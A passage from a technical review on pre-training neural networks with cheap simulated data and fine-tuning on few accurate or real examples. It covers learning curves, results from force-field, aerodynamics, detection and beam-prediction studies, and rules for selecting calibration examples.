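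Before fine-tuning, all the pre-trained networks had almost the same error on the accurate energies, no matter how much pre-training data they were trained on. The error was about 0.018 electronvolts per atom, which is also the average difference between the accurate labels and the pre-training labels. The networks had learned to reproduce the less accurate method, including its mistakes, and more data from that method could not fix this. The extra data helped only after fine-tuning. Two pre-training sets can therefore give equal zero-shot scores but differ greatly in how much they help fine-tuning.

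Error on the cheap task was a much better guide. Let *x* be the network's error on cheap labels it had not trained on, and *y* its error on accurate labels after fine-tuning. Gardner and colleagues found that

log *y* = *m* log *x* + *c*,

a straight line when both errors are plotted on logarithmic scales. It is equivalent to saying that *y* is proportional to *x*^*m*. The slope *m* was 1.35 and barely changed with the number of accurate labels. Halving the pre-training error therefore multiplies the final error by 0.5^1.35, or about 0.39, which is a reduction of about 60 percent. Similar lines appeared with a second network design.

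A developer could use such a line to decide whether more pre-training data is worth generating. They can estimate *m* and *c* by pre-training a few networks on different amounts of data and fine-tuning each one. But the line holds only for one pre-training simulator and one network size. With labels from xTB, a faster and less accurate method, the slope was 0.81, so halving the pre-training error cut the final error by only about 43 percent. The final error was also higher for the same pre-training error. Comparing two simulators by their pre-training errors would be misleading, since a lower error may only mean that the task is easier.

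Larger networks gained more from each improvement in pre-training. *OmniLearned* similarly found that bigger jet networks did better after fine-tuning. But among Gardner and colleagues' force fields with the same pre-training error, the smaller ones did better after fine-tuning, perhaps because they were less likely to overfit the few accurate labels.

The line doesn't level off in the range tested, whereas *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer* includes an error that more synthetic images can't remove. This may be because the molecular inputs were similar in both stages, while synthetic images differ from real photographs.

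### What to pre-train and what to freeze

Gardner and colleagues also changed one part of the training procedure at a time. When they pre-trained only on energies from the cheap simulator, for the same molecules used later in fine-tuning, the networks did no better than without pre-training. Pre-training on forces alone helped a great deal, and using forces and energies together cut the error by up to 65 percent. A molecule has one energy but three force values for every atom, or about 42 for a typical molecule in this dataset, so forces contain much more detail. The nearest parallel in perception is a simulator that labels every pixel when the calibration set labels only a few. If the parallel holds, developers should pre-train on the most detailed labels the cheap simulator can produce.

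Freezing most of the network and training only its last part gave worse results than training all the weights, regardless of the amount of accurate data. The gap was wider after pre-training on the cruder xTB labels. As the amount of accurate data grew, the partly frozen networks stopped improving, while the fully trained ones continued to improve. This does not contradict Wang and Deng, who froze a part of their stereo network that had trained on photographs and not on the cheap simulator. Gardner and colleagues did not test for forgetting.

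Using different molecules in the two stages lowered the error by 15 percent compared with using the same ones twice, because the network saw more variety. In the cosmology study, pairing had made no difference. Pre-training on less accurate labels for the test molecules themselves lowered the error by another 15 percent. These labels thus helped with molecules for which the network had no accurate labels, as a cheap simulator is meant to do for unseen scenarios. The gain was modest, however, and it disappeared with xTB labels.

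They also compared fine-tuning with a form of joint training, in which one network learns both kinds of label at once, with a separate output for each. With 100,000 molecules, joint training cut the error by 55 percent and fine-tuning by 65 percent. In joint training, the shared part of the network had to fit labels from two methods that disagree. A smaller network of a different design did better with joint training when data were scarce, but fine-tuning did better as the data grew. Joint training also handled three kinds of label easily, and xTB labels could then replace three quarters of the density-functional labels with little loss.

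### Car aerodynamics and the computing budget

Engineers who design cars simulate the airflow around each shape, and an accurate simulation can take days. In *NeuralCFD*, Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the pressure on a car's surface directly from its shape. They pre-trained it on 4,000 less accurate simulations that average out the turbulence, then fine-tuned it on accurate ones that compute the larger swirls of air away from the car's surface. The accurate simulations divide the space around the car into 160 million cells, compared with 8 to 16 million for the less accurate ones, and take orders of magnitude more computation.

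Bleeker and colleagues found that a pre-trained network fine-tuned on half of the accurate simulations did 1 percent better than a network trained from scratch on all of them. When the pre-trained network also used all of them, its error was 40 percent lower. This is squared error, so the typical size of a mistake fell by about 23 percent. Pre-training helped even with the full accurate dataset, which suggests, as the researchers conclude, that the dataset was too small to train such a network on its own.

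These comparisons count examples, but a developer pays for computing. *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* (2026) compares datasets that took equal amounts of computing to produce, in more than 7,000 training runs on simulated physical systems. The best mixtures of rough, fast simulations and accurate ones reached the same error as accurate ones alone with up to 6.3 times less computing for the data. Setinek, Galletti and Brandstetter (2025) found in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Scaling Laws of Neural Surrogates in CFD* that the best mixture also changes with the computing budget. Both studies concern the mix of data, not the order of training. In the force-field study, which did use two stages, the labels that took the least computing were a sensible choice for small budgets, and a more compute-intensive method closer to the target was better for large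 ones.

### How similar the simulators must be

The benefit of pre-training shrinks as the cheap simulator becomes less like the realistic one. Faza, Zakaria and colleagues (2026), in *On Multifidelity Neural Operator for Data-Driven PDE Predictions*, tested this with networks that predict how pressure varies in a fluid flowing through porous material. They made two less accurate versions of the same data. One came from a simulation on a coarser grid and differed from the accurate data by 0.026 on average. The other kept only the two strongest patterns in the solutions and differed by 0.151. Each fine-tuned network first trained on 150 of the less accurate examples. The table gives the average error over ten random splits of the data.

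| Accurate examples | Accurate data only | Pre-trained on coarse-grid data | Pre-trained on simplified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.227 | 0.027 | 0.076 |
| 25 | 0.089 | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

With 15 accurate examples, pre-training cut the error by 88 percent using the closer simulator and by 66 percent using the cruder one. With 50 accurate examples, the reductions were 45 and 21 percent. With 50 accurate examples and only 50 from the cruder simulator, the reduction was 12 percent, which is within the variation between splits. A crude simulator is thus still useful when accurate data are very scarce, but 50 accurate examples removed most of its advantage on this simple problem.

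Fine-tuning was the only approach that consistently beat training on accurate data alone. The alternatives included a network that learns the difference between the rough and accurate answers, and another that takes the rough answer as an extra input. With the cruder simulator and 50 accurate examples, the network that learned the difference had an error of 0.120, almost four times that of the network trained only on accurate data. Faza and colleagues hypothesize, without proof, that feeding rough answers into the final model worsens its predictions when those answers are far off, whereas fine-tuning uses them only to set the starting weights.

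In an experiment in *Multifidelity Simulation-Based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators*, Krouglova, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of pre-training depends on both how much information the two simulators' outputs share and how that information is arranged. As in the cosmology study, their networks estimate a simulator's settings from its output. They first added more and more noise to a cheap simulator, so that its output had less in common with the realistic one's. Pre-training helped less and less, until it was no better than training from scratch. They then reversed the order of the numbers in the cheap simulator's output, which seriously reduced the benefit of pre-training even though it removed no information. A stereo simulator with its left and right cameras swapped would presumably have the same fault. Its images would contain everything needed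 to measure distance, but the network would learn to look for each match in the wrong direction.

The cheap simulator should also vary the same things as the realistic one. In another of their tests, the realistic simulator modelled a network of about 5,000 nerve cells with 24 adjustable settings, and the cheap one was a set of equations that covered only 12 of them. Pre-training still helped, but the gain shrank as more settings were missing. For perception, the equivalent would be a cheap simulator that cannot produce rain or darkness.

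### Cheap data as a supplement

Cheap data can be most useful as a small addition to a large realistic dataset. In *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a racing car. The controller receives measurements of the car's motion and the track's shape instead of camera images, so the study covers control, not perception. The cheap simulator is a short set of equations for the car's motion, and the realistic one is the racing game Assetto Corsa, which has laser-scanned tracks.

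After pre-training on recorded laps, the controller practised on the Silverstone circuit in the realistic simulator. It continued to train on the pre-training data during practice, but that data's share was gradually reduced to half, so the method combines fine-tuning with joint training. The table gives the results by the number of recorded time steps, in millions.

| Cheap steps | Realistic steps | Best lap (seconds) | Failures | Miles per failure |
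|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none completed | 50 | 0.03 |
| 39 | 0 | 115.90 | 46 | 3.98 |
| 0 | 36 | 114.16 | 18 | 34.62 |
| 39 | 1 | 112.90 | 19 | 33.46 |
| 3 | 36 | 112.17 | 11 | 68.80 |

Pre-training only on data from the less realistic simulator produced a controller that could eventually complete a lap but failed almost as often as one with no pre-training. Adding a million realistic steps, less than 3 percent of the total, made it about as safe as a controller pre-trained on 36 million realistic steps, and faster. The best result came from adding a little of the less realistic data to a lot of realistic data. This mixture worked because the realistic laps came from six other circuits, while the less realistic laps included Silverstone itself.

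To find out what the laps from the simple simulator contributed, Remonda and colleagues hid parts of their data from the controller. The controller failed 18 times without any simple laps, 14 times with only the information about the track's shape, 27 times with only the information about the car's motion, and 11 times with both. The simple simulator thus seems to have helped mainly by showing the controller an unfamiliar track, and its simplified physics was useful only in combination with that. Randomly varying the car's grip, mass and engine power did not improve pre-training on simple laps alone, but it raised the distance per failure from 11.3 to 13.3 miles when pre-training also included realistic laps from one other circuit.

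The researchers then used the same method on a full-size car on an oval track. A controller pre-trained on simulated data and fine-tuned on 11 minutes of real driving succeeded in three of eight runs. With 44 minutes, about 1 percent as much data as in pre-training, it succeeded in all eight. A controller trained on the real driving alone behaved so erratically that they stopped the test.

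## How many realistic examples are needed

To find the perception equivalent of Remonda and colleagues' 44 minutes of real driving, researchers take a large labelled dataset and set most of it aside. They keep the synthetic data fixed, fine-tune copies of the same network on real sets of different sizes, and compare the copies on real test images. Most of this work concerns object detection, and the calibration sets below are real recordings unless otherwise noted.

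A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a class and a confidence. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box by more than a set amount, often 50 percent. Precision is the percentage of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the percentage of labelled objects that it finds. Average precision combines the two over all confidence levels into one score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Some researchers also average it over stricter overlap thresholds, which lowers the score, so the scores below are comparable only within a study.

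### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how error falls as the number of training examples *n* grows. In many experiments it roughly follows a power law,

error ≈ *a n*^(−*b*),

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent *b* sets the price of further progress. If *b* is 0.5, halving the error takes four times as many examples, and if *b* is 0.25 it takes sixteen times as many. Researchers train on a few small subsets, fit *a* and *b*, and read off how many examples a target accuracy would require.

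Extrapolating a learning curve to estimate how much data is needed is sensitive to small errors. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where a network needed 900,000 images to reach 67 percent accuracy. They fitted a power law and three similar curves to results from up to 600,000 images. The curves predicted the accuracy at 900,000 images to within 1 to 6 percent, but misjudged the number of images needed by 120,000 to 310,000, because where a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in data. Fits to only 125,000 images were much worse.

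Mahmood and colleagues found that each type of curve nearly always either overestimated or underestimated the data needed, so using several gives a rough upper and lower limit. They recommend collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the curves after each. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) joins two power laws, and this combination predicted data needs better than a single power law in most cases. Curves fitted to a few hundred calibration examples call for particular caution, because developers want predictions for dataset sizes far from that range.

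### Detection experiments from 2019 to 2022

Nowruzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2019), in *How much real data do we actually need*, trained a small detector from random weights to find cars and pedestrians. They used three real driving datasets, each with 13,000 training images, and three synthetic ones. They compared mixing, a form of joint training, with pre-training on synthetic images and then fine-tuning on 10, 5 or 2.5 percent of a real dataset. The table shows results for synthetic images from a video game and a real dataset that combines KITTI with Cityscapes, another set of street photographs. The scores are low partly because they are averaged over strict overlap and confidence thresholds.

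| Training data | Pedestrian precision | Pedestrian recall | Car precision | Car recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 real images | 39.0 | 12.1 | 62.4 | 36.4 |
| 1,300 real images | 33.3 | 8.5 | 57.8 | 31.1 |
| 1,300 real images mixed with synthetic | 42.5 | 11.6 | 58.6 | 30.1 |
| Synthetic, then 1,300 real images | 35.1 | 15.4 | 59.5 | 37.3 |

The detector trained on synthetic images and then on 1,300 real ones found slightly more cars than the one trained on ten times as many real images, but its boxes were less precise. In all nine pairings of a real and a synthetic dataset, using 10 percent of the real images, fine-tuning gave higher recall for both cars and pedestrians than training on a mix of real and synthetic images. Its precision on pedestrians was lower in eight of the nine. Mixing always gave lower car recall than training on the 1,300 real images alone.

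With 325 real images, the fine-tuned detector's car recall was still 33.3, higher than the 31.1 from training on 1,300 real images alone, though its precision was two points lower. Real-only training lost accuracy faster as the number of images shrank. On this dataset, removing the first 11,700 images lowered pedestrian precision by 5.7 points, and removing the next 650 lowered it by another 5.5. Nowruzi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning works better than mixing simulated and real images, but they did not report how much the results vary between repeated runs.

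Burdorf, Plum and Hasenklever (2022), in *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training*, ran every experiment five times, each with a new random choice of images. They used 2,727 training images from Cityscapes and 25,000 from Synscapes, a synthetic dataset that copies many of Cityscapes' camera settings. With all the images, mixing the two datasets scored 38.4 and fine-tuning scored 37.1, a difference they judged not significant. For pedestrians, mixing led by 2.6 points, about twice the larger of the two standard deviations, so if anything their results favour mixing.

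They then trained on mixtures of different sizes, in which 5 to 100 percent of the images were real, and fitted a power law for each percentage. They used the fitted lines to estimate how many images were needed to match a detector trained on all 2,727 real images.

| Real share of the mixture | All images needed, average over classes | Real images needed, average over classes | Real images needed, cars | Real images needed, pedestrians |
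|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18,166 | 908 | 1,744 | 538 |
| 10% | 7,783 | 778 | 1,844 | 778 |
| 20% | 5,685 | 1,137 | 2,337 | 1,122 |
| 50% | 2,427 | 1,214 | 2,337 | 1,607 |
| 100% | 2,727 | 2,727 | 2,727 | 2,727 |

The often-repeated saving of "up to 70%" comes from the 10 percent row, where 778 real images replace 2,727. Burdorf and colleagues recommend real shares of 5 to 20 percent on this basis. The 70 percent figure comes from mixing, not from two-stage training, and it is an average over very different classes. Pedestrians needed 20 percent of the real images, but cars needed 64 percent. Cityscapes has many cars and few pedestrians, while Synscapes was designed to have more pedestrians than cars, so the synthetic images supplied mainly what the real ones lacked. The 64 percent is an extrapolation, because that mixture would contain about 33,000 synthetic images and Burdorf and colleagues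 had 25,000.

*Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (Vanherle, Moonen and colleagues, 2022) tested models on finding metal parts in an industrial setting. Training always used 3,510 images, with only the split between real and synthetic varying. Fine-tuning on a small number of real images gave an average precision of 82.05, about 10 points above training on synthetic images alone and almost 5 above training on real images alone. The best mixture, with five synthetic images for each real one, scored 80.13. Fine-tuning on 1,755 real images, half the total, reached 83.7, so most of the gain came from the first few real images.

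Much of fine-tuning's 10-point lead came from retraining every layer of the network. The synthetic-only network had kept its feature-extracting layers frozen at weights learned from ordinary photographs. When Vanherle and colleagues retrained every layer on synthetic images alone, the score rose from 71.52 to 81.26, less than a point below the fine-tuned result. The real-only and mixed networks apparently had frozen layers too, which would also inflate fine-tuning's lead over them.

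### A warehouse with 160 photographs

Small firms often have far fewer real images than these studies used. Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025), in *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, imitated such a firm by photographing wooden pallets in a local industrial warehouse. They used 160 photographs for training, 20 to decide when to stop training and 20 for testing. Another 20 test photographs showed less familiar cases, in which the pallets had other colours, were in other positions or were more hidden behind objects.

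They also rendered three synthetic sets of 500 images each. The realistic set imitates a warehouse, with plausible lighting and layouts. The half-realistic set mixes in unusual textures and coloured lights. The random set varies more, with surfaces of animal fur or artificial grass, odd objects such as wheelchairs and televisions, and large changes in camera position and focus. Rendering 500 images took about two hours on one graphics card.

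Bay and colleagues took a detector already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs and trained it further on every combination of 16, 80 or 160 real images and 50, 250 or 500 synthetic ones (10, 50 or 100 percent of each set). They tried both mixing the two kinds of images and training on the synthetic ones first, then the real ones, with ten runs for each setting.

Detectors trained on synthetic images alone, up to 500 of them, did far worse on the familiar test photographs than detectors trained on real images. At best, they beat a detector trained on only 16 photographs. The random set gave the best synthetic-only results on the unfamiliar photographs.

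Synthetic images helped most when combined with the 10 percent real set, which contains 16 photographs. Training on those photographs alone gave an average precision of 64.3 on familiar photographs and 46.6 on unfamiliar ones, and adding any of the three synthetic sets improved both scores. With 80 or 160 real photographs, the synthetic images still tended to help, but by less. Half-realistic images helped most on familiar photographs and did little or nothing for unfamiliar ones, while random images did the reverse. A developer who cares about unseen scenarios could therefore choose the wrong simulator by testing only on familiar images.

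Training in two stages usually beat mixing simulated and real images, especially with few real photographs, but by less than earlier work had reported. Bay and colleagues describe the effects as modest and sometimes no larger than the variation between runs. The measured variation also leaves out the choice of images, because all ten runs at a given setting used the same ones. With only 16 photographs, choosing a different 16 might have changed the result more than a different random start. The two test sets have 20 images each, and the unfamiliar images all came from one site.

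Across the four detection studies, fine-tuning did as well as mixing or slightly better. The only study that drew new images for each run found no significant difference. In the others, fine-tuning's lead was small or inconsistent, or could not be separated from the effects of other changes.

*Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (2026) tests detectors for cowpea flowers and pods with even fewer labelled real images (0, 1, 5 and 10). Synthetic images helped most when there was one real image, and helped more with pods, which are harder to detect than flowers. On pods in a field absent from the original training data, ten real images plus synthetic ones gave an average precision of 47.9, compared with 51.3 for the baseline. A detector pre-trained only on general photographs scored almost zero.

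### When the simulated data add nothing

A large gain from fine-tuning does not show that pre-training helped. In *UnrealEvent*, Schoovaerts, Ning and Vandewalle (2026) trained a detector for event cameras, whose pixels report only changes in brightness, on 50,692 labelled frames of vehicles and pedestrians rendered in a game engine. On real traffic recordings, its average precision was 7.4 for vehicles and 5.9 for pedestrians before fine-tuning, and 60.6 and 35.6 after fine-tuning on 2,436 real images.

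Pre-training on the synthetic frames and fine-tuning on 2,436 real images beat the zero-shot scores, but did no better than training from scratch on the same real images. Two choices may have contributed. Every simulated pedestrian was the same 3D figure in its default appearance, so the pre-training data had almost no variety in that class. Schoovaerts and colleagues also froze the detector's feature-extracting layers during fine-tuning, which kept features learned from an imperfect simulation. Gardner and colleagues' force fields did worse with most layers frozen.

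### The wireless result of 30 percent

In a frequently quoted result from radio, Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* that 30 percent of the real data gave about 98 percent of full accuracy. Their network helps a base station choose which of 128 narrow beams to use for each phone. Trying every beam takes time, so the station measures the signal strength of a few wider beams and the network predicts the best narrow one. The simulator is a digital twin, a model of one particular site.

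Khan and colleagues pre-trained the network on 57,144 examples from the twin, then fine-tuned it on some of the 24,485 examples from the target site. With 30 percent of those, or about 7,300, and measurements of 12 wide beams, the network reached roughly 98 percent of the top-2 accuracy of one trained on all 24,485. Top-2 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the best beam is among the network's two most likely choices.

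However, the "real" site was itself a simulation. Khan and colleagues generated both datasets with the same program, physical rules and 3D model of downtown Boston. The twin differed only in that it had no foliage and its buildings were shifted by 2 metres. The 30 percent is therefore an estimate of the data needed to correct those two faults, and it does not carry over to a sim-to-real gap.

Real radio signals differ more from simulated ones. *AIRMap* (2025) finds that signal levels measured at real locations differ substantially from ray-traced ones, even at the simulator's most detailed setting. *Do Ray-Traced Cities Make a Better Channel Prior for an Unseen Site?* (2026) reports a simulation result that reversed on measured signals.

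The approach can still work well on real measurements when the problem is simple. *Digital Twin Based Beam Prediction* (Jiang and Alkhateeb, 2023) used recordings from a car that drove along two streets past a base station. A network predicted the best of 16 beams from the car's position. It did fairly well after training only on simulated data, and a small number of real examples made it nearly optimal. This task was easier to simulate than most vision tasks because the signal mostly travelled straight from the car to the station, so the simulator could ignore reflections, and the right beam depended largely on direction.

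Khan and colleagues' comparison also lacks the baseline that mattered for the event camera, a network trained from scratch on the same 30 percent of the target data used for fine-tuning. They compared the fine-tuned network with one trained on all the target data. If the learning curve is flat, a network with no pre-training might also come close to full accuracy with 30 percent of the data.

### Why a saving depends on the target accuracy

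In this invented example, a detector trained only on real images has an error of 10/*n*^0.5, where *n* is the number of real images, and a pre-trained detector has an error of 1.2/*n*^0.25 after fine-tuning. The pre-trained detector has a much lower error when *n* is small, but its curve is flatter. Burdorf and colleagues' fitted lines were also flatter when the real share was smaller. Solving each formula for *n* gives the number of real images needed to reach a given error.

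| Target error | Real images only | Pre-trained, then fine-tuned | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 625 | 81 | 87% |
| 30% | 1,111 | 256 | 77% |
| 20% | 2,500 | 1,296 | 48% |
| 15% | 4,444 | 4,096 | 8% |

A report could therefore claim either 87 percent or 8 percent for the same two detectors. The curves cross at about 4,800 images, where the error is about 14 percent. According to the formulas, pre-training would increase the error beyond that point. In practice the curves may merge instead, because in Li and Zou's theory the effect of pre-training fades as fine-tuning goes on. Gardner and colleagues also found, in their work on molecules, that the benefit shrank as the number of accurate labels grew.

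If the error curves with and without pre-training have the same exponent, pre-training saves the same percentage of real images at every target error, but that percentage depends on the exponent. Suppose pre-training cuts the error by a quarter for any number of real images. With an exponent of 0.5, it saves 44 percent of the images, because 1 − 0.75² is 0.44. With an exponent of 0.25, it saves 68 percent, because 1 − 0.75⁴ is 0.68. A large saving may therefore be due more to a flat curve than to a good simulator.

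Accepting slightly lower accuracy also saves data, even without simulation. On the real-only curve above, 2,500 images give 80 percent accuracy. Reaching 98 percent of that, or 78.4 percent, takes about 2,140 images, which is 14 percent fewer. With the flatter exponent of 0.25, the saving would be about 27 percent. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) gives a real example of this trade-off. Its largest saving, about 40 percent fewer real images, came with a drop in test accuracy of 1.8 percent in one case and 2.8 percent in another.

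### Real examples for testing

Developers also need real examples, separate from the calibration set, to find out whether the synthetic data helped. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, argue that the simulator's output alone is not enough to tell. They describe a test that uses real examples one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

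The test compares a model trained on real data with one trained on real and synthetic data together, though the same arithmetic would work for a two-stage model. It works like a series of bets that the synthetic data helped, starting with a stake of 1. In a simple version for right-or-wrong answers, the stake is multiplied by 1.5 when only the model with synthetic data is right, halved when only the other model is right, and left unchanged otherwise. If the synthetic data are useless, the stake does not grow on average, and a developer who accepts the data when the stake reaches 20 has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, however long the test runs. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 26, but each pair of a win and a loss shrinks the stake by a quarter.

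Tao and colleagues also propose a faster version that needs substantially fewer real examples, but it assumes that synthetic data cannot make the model worse on average. This is risky with a cheap simulator because, under Li and Zou's condition, pre-training can do harm when the starting network is already good.

### What the curves leave out

Nearly all of these curves show error on scenes much like those in the calibration set. Nowruzi and colleagues tested each detector on images from the same dataset as its real training images. Burdorf and colleagues trained and tested on Cityscapes. Vanherle and colleagues held out whole scenes for testing, but these contained the same kinds of metal part, photographed from a limited range of positions. Khan and colleagues' phones were all in one area of 200 by 230 metres, so the 7,300 fine-tuning examples, if spread evenly, included one for about every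 six square metres.

Such a learning curve can flatten because the network has learned all it can from the calibration scenes, even if its error on other scenes is still high. In the earlier example with two weights, the curve would have reached zero error and the developer would have appeared to have enough data, although the network still made errors on other scenes.

The count *n* also does not reflect how varied the examples are. A thousand consecutive video frames from one street vary far less than a thousand photographs from different streets, and the exponent fitted to one kind of set does not apply to the other. To estimate the data needed for unseen scenarios, a developer would have to hold out entire sites, weather conditions or types of object and plot the error on them as a separate curve. Bay and colleagues' pallet results are a small example of why the two curves must be separate,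 since the synthetic set that helped most on familiar photographs helped least on unfamiliar ones.

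## How to choose the realistic examples

Two calibration sets of the same size can differ greatly in usefulness. In the example with two weights, one well-chosen scene helped more than any number of scenes of another kind. A developer who can collect only 200 realistic scenes has to decide which ones to collect and how many to use for purposes other than fine-tuning.

With a realistic simulator, a developer can generate any scene, but each one requires computation. With real data, the developer chooses from a large pool of unlabelled recordings and pays mainly for the labels. Active learning uses the current model's output to help select which examples people label next.

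### Five rules and how they fail

The simplest rule is to draw scenes at random from the conditions the model will meet in use. The calibration set then has the right mix of inputs, and the average error on a held-out random sample is a fair estimate of the average error in use. But a random sample contains few examples of rare conditions. If one scene in a hundred is foggy, a random sample of 200 scenes includes two foggy ones on average, and 13 percent of such samples include none.

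Even coverage ensures that rare conditions appear in the dataset. The developer lists the factors that vary, such as weather, distance and material, and collects scenes at every level of each. Five factors with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, too many for 200 scenes, but 16 well-chosen scenes can include every pair of levels from any two factors. This method covers only the listed factors and gives very unusual conditions as many scenes as common ones. If nobody has sorted the recordings by factor, a program can compare images by the features a network extracts and pick images whose features differ widely, but it tends to pick oddities, such as a picture taken through a dirty lens.

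A developer can also choose the scenes where the pre-trained model is least certain, on the assumption that it is most often wrong there. This misses scenes where the model is confidently wrong, a particular danger after training in simulation. For example, a model that has never seen a glass door may detect only the wall behind it, with high confidence. Uncertain scenes also tend to resemble one another, so the fine-tuning set can fill up with near-duplicates. The method suits real recordings better than a realistic simulator, because the simulator must render an image before the developer can measure the model's uncertainty about it.

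Another rule is to choose the scenes where the cheap and realistic simulators differ most. Fine-tuning is meant to correct such differences, so scenes that look similar in both should add little. However, measuring the difference for every candidate scene would mean rendering them all in the realistic simulator, which takes the computing that the developer wants to save. The developer can instead render a few scenes in both simulators, fit a statistical model that predicts the difference for other scenes, and next render those where the prediction is large or uncertain. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) describes a related procedure for engineering simulations, which chooses both where to run the next simulation and how accurate a version to use. The difference is a poor guide when it concerns something irrelevant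 to the task, such as the texture of the sky, or when the realistic simulator is the one that is wrong.

Finally, a developer can concentrate on rare dangerous cases, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, because a mistake there does far more harm than one on an empty road. But if near-collisions make up half the fine-tuning set and only a thousandth of real driving, the model may expect them too often and raise false alarms. Fine-tuning on very hard cases, such as glass surfaces, can also make the model worse.

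### Selection by uncertainty, step by step

In *Bayesian Active Learning for Sim-to-Real Robotic Perception*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested uncertainty-based selection on an object detector for robots. They trained the detector on rendered images with domain randomisation, then fine-tuned it on hand-labelled real photographs.

To measure uncertainty, they turned the detector into an approximate Bayesian neural network, which represents a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. They ran each photograph through the network 10 times, each time using dropout to switch off a different random tenth of the units in part of the network. The average of the 10 runs gives a probability *p* for each class of object, and the spread of the predicted boxes measures the uncertainty in an object's position.

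The uncertainty about an object's class is the sum over all classes of

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

Each term is largest when *p* is 0.5, where it equals 0.69, and falls to 0.20 when *p* is 0.95. Feng and colleagues added a second term that grows with the spread of the boxes and gave it a small weight, 0.01 on most of their data. They then scored each photograph by the average or the highest value over all its objects.

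The photographs with the highest uncertainty scores tended to come from a few classes. For example, a detector trained in simulation might be unsure about every mug and confident about every door handle. If only the most uncertain photographs were labeled, they would be nearly all mugs, and fine-tuning on them would neglect the other objects.

Feng and colleagues addressed this by discarding a random half of the pool before ranking the rest. This removes many of the mug photographs, so the selection has to go further down the list and reaches other objects. On a set of indoor laboratory objects, selection without this step gave an average precision of 74.8, compared with 75.7 for random choice and 77.1 for selection with the step. Discarding half the pool helped in 10 of the 12 versions of the method they tried.

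A person then labels the selected photographs, the researchers fine-tune the detector on them, and the cycle repeats with the updated detector. For the indoor objects, they ran ten rounds of 20 photographs. The table compares selection rules on three sets of real photographs. Each figure is the average precision over the ten rounds, averaged over three runs.

| Selection rule | Indoor objects (5 classes) | Outdoor objects (3 classes) | Household objects (21 classes) |
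|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.7 | 81.4 | 65.2 |
| Uncertainty, after discarding half the pool | 77.1 | 82.2 | 63.5 |
| Even coverage of image features | 75.0 | 85.6 | 61.1 |
| Coverage and uncertainty combined | 75.7 | 85.0 | 65.2 |
| Most informative group of images | 72.9 | 82.0 | 64.8 |

No selection rule was best for all three sets of objects. On the indoor objects, where the sim-to-real gap was small, the detector needed 180 labelled photographs to match one trained on real data when Feng and colleagues selected by uncertainty, and more than 200 under every other rule. On the outdoor objects, where the gap was large, selecting for even coverage worked best. It closed 95 percent of the gap with 400 photographs, compared with 640 for uncertainty and more than 800 for random choice. On the household objects, no rule did better than random choice.

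Feng and colleagues attribute the household result to the number of classes, which makes it hard to keep the selection balanced. Their measurements support this only in part. Uncertainty-based selection was less balanced across classes than random choice for both the household and the indoor objects, but it gave worse results for the household objects and better results for the indoor ones. The comparison also leaves out the 100 further labelled photographs they used from each set to choose settings such as the share of the pool to discard. Five rounds of selection on the indoor objects used the same number of labels.

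### Gains in recent studies

Yan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TC-ADA*, chose 46 of 2,975 real street images for labelling. Their task was semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road or cyclist to every pixel. The score is the mean intersection over union, which divides the area that both the prediction and the label assign to a class by the area that either assigns to it, then averages over the classes.

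They selected all 46 images in one round. A network pre-trained on photographs summarised each image as a whole and in eight separate regions, so that small objects were not lost in an overall average. A program then picked images one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest product of three numbers: the distance to the nearest image already picked, a weight that is lower for isolated oddities, and a weight that is higher for images containing rare classes. Unlike uncertainty-based selection, which favours images the model is unsure about, the rare-class weight counted only objects that the model recognised confidently, because uncertain regions are often just blurred outlines.

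With video-game images as the synthetic data, the 46 selected, labelled real images gave a score of 80.6, compared with 82.5 for training on all 2,975. The best method that used a random subset of 46 scored 75.9. The 4.7-point difference does not come from selection alone, because Yan, Qian and colleagues also used a different training procedure. Both methods trained on synthetic, labelled real and unlabelled real images together, rather than fine-tuning on a calibration set.

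The training procedure may matter more than the choice of images. Three earlier methods that chose images over five rounds scored between 68.8 and 74.6 with the same network, all lower than the best method with randomly chosen images. *RAFT* (Humes, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a segmentation method unrelated to the optical-flow network of that name, combines active learning with data augmentation. It beat one of these earlier methods by only 0.4 points on video-game images and 2.1 on another synthetic set.

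Uncertainty-based selection has produced much larger gains in physics, where conditions suit it better. In *Active Learning with Bayesian Multi-Fidelity Laplace Neural Operators for Oscillatory Parametric PDEs*, Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how a simplified model of air currents changes over time. They started with many rough simulations and three accurate ones. At each step they ran the accurate simulator at the settings where the network's predictions were least certain.

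With five accurate simulations, the average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 5.9 percent when the additional simulations were chosen at random. With nine, the errors were 1.5 and 4.6 percent. Only two settings varied, and the network's uncertainty closely matched its actual error across their whole range. The rough data were made by applying a formula to the accurate data, so the gap between the two was unusually regular. Camera images vary in far more ways, and a network's uncertainty about them is a less reliable sign of error.

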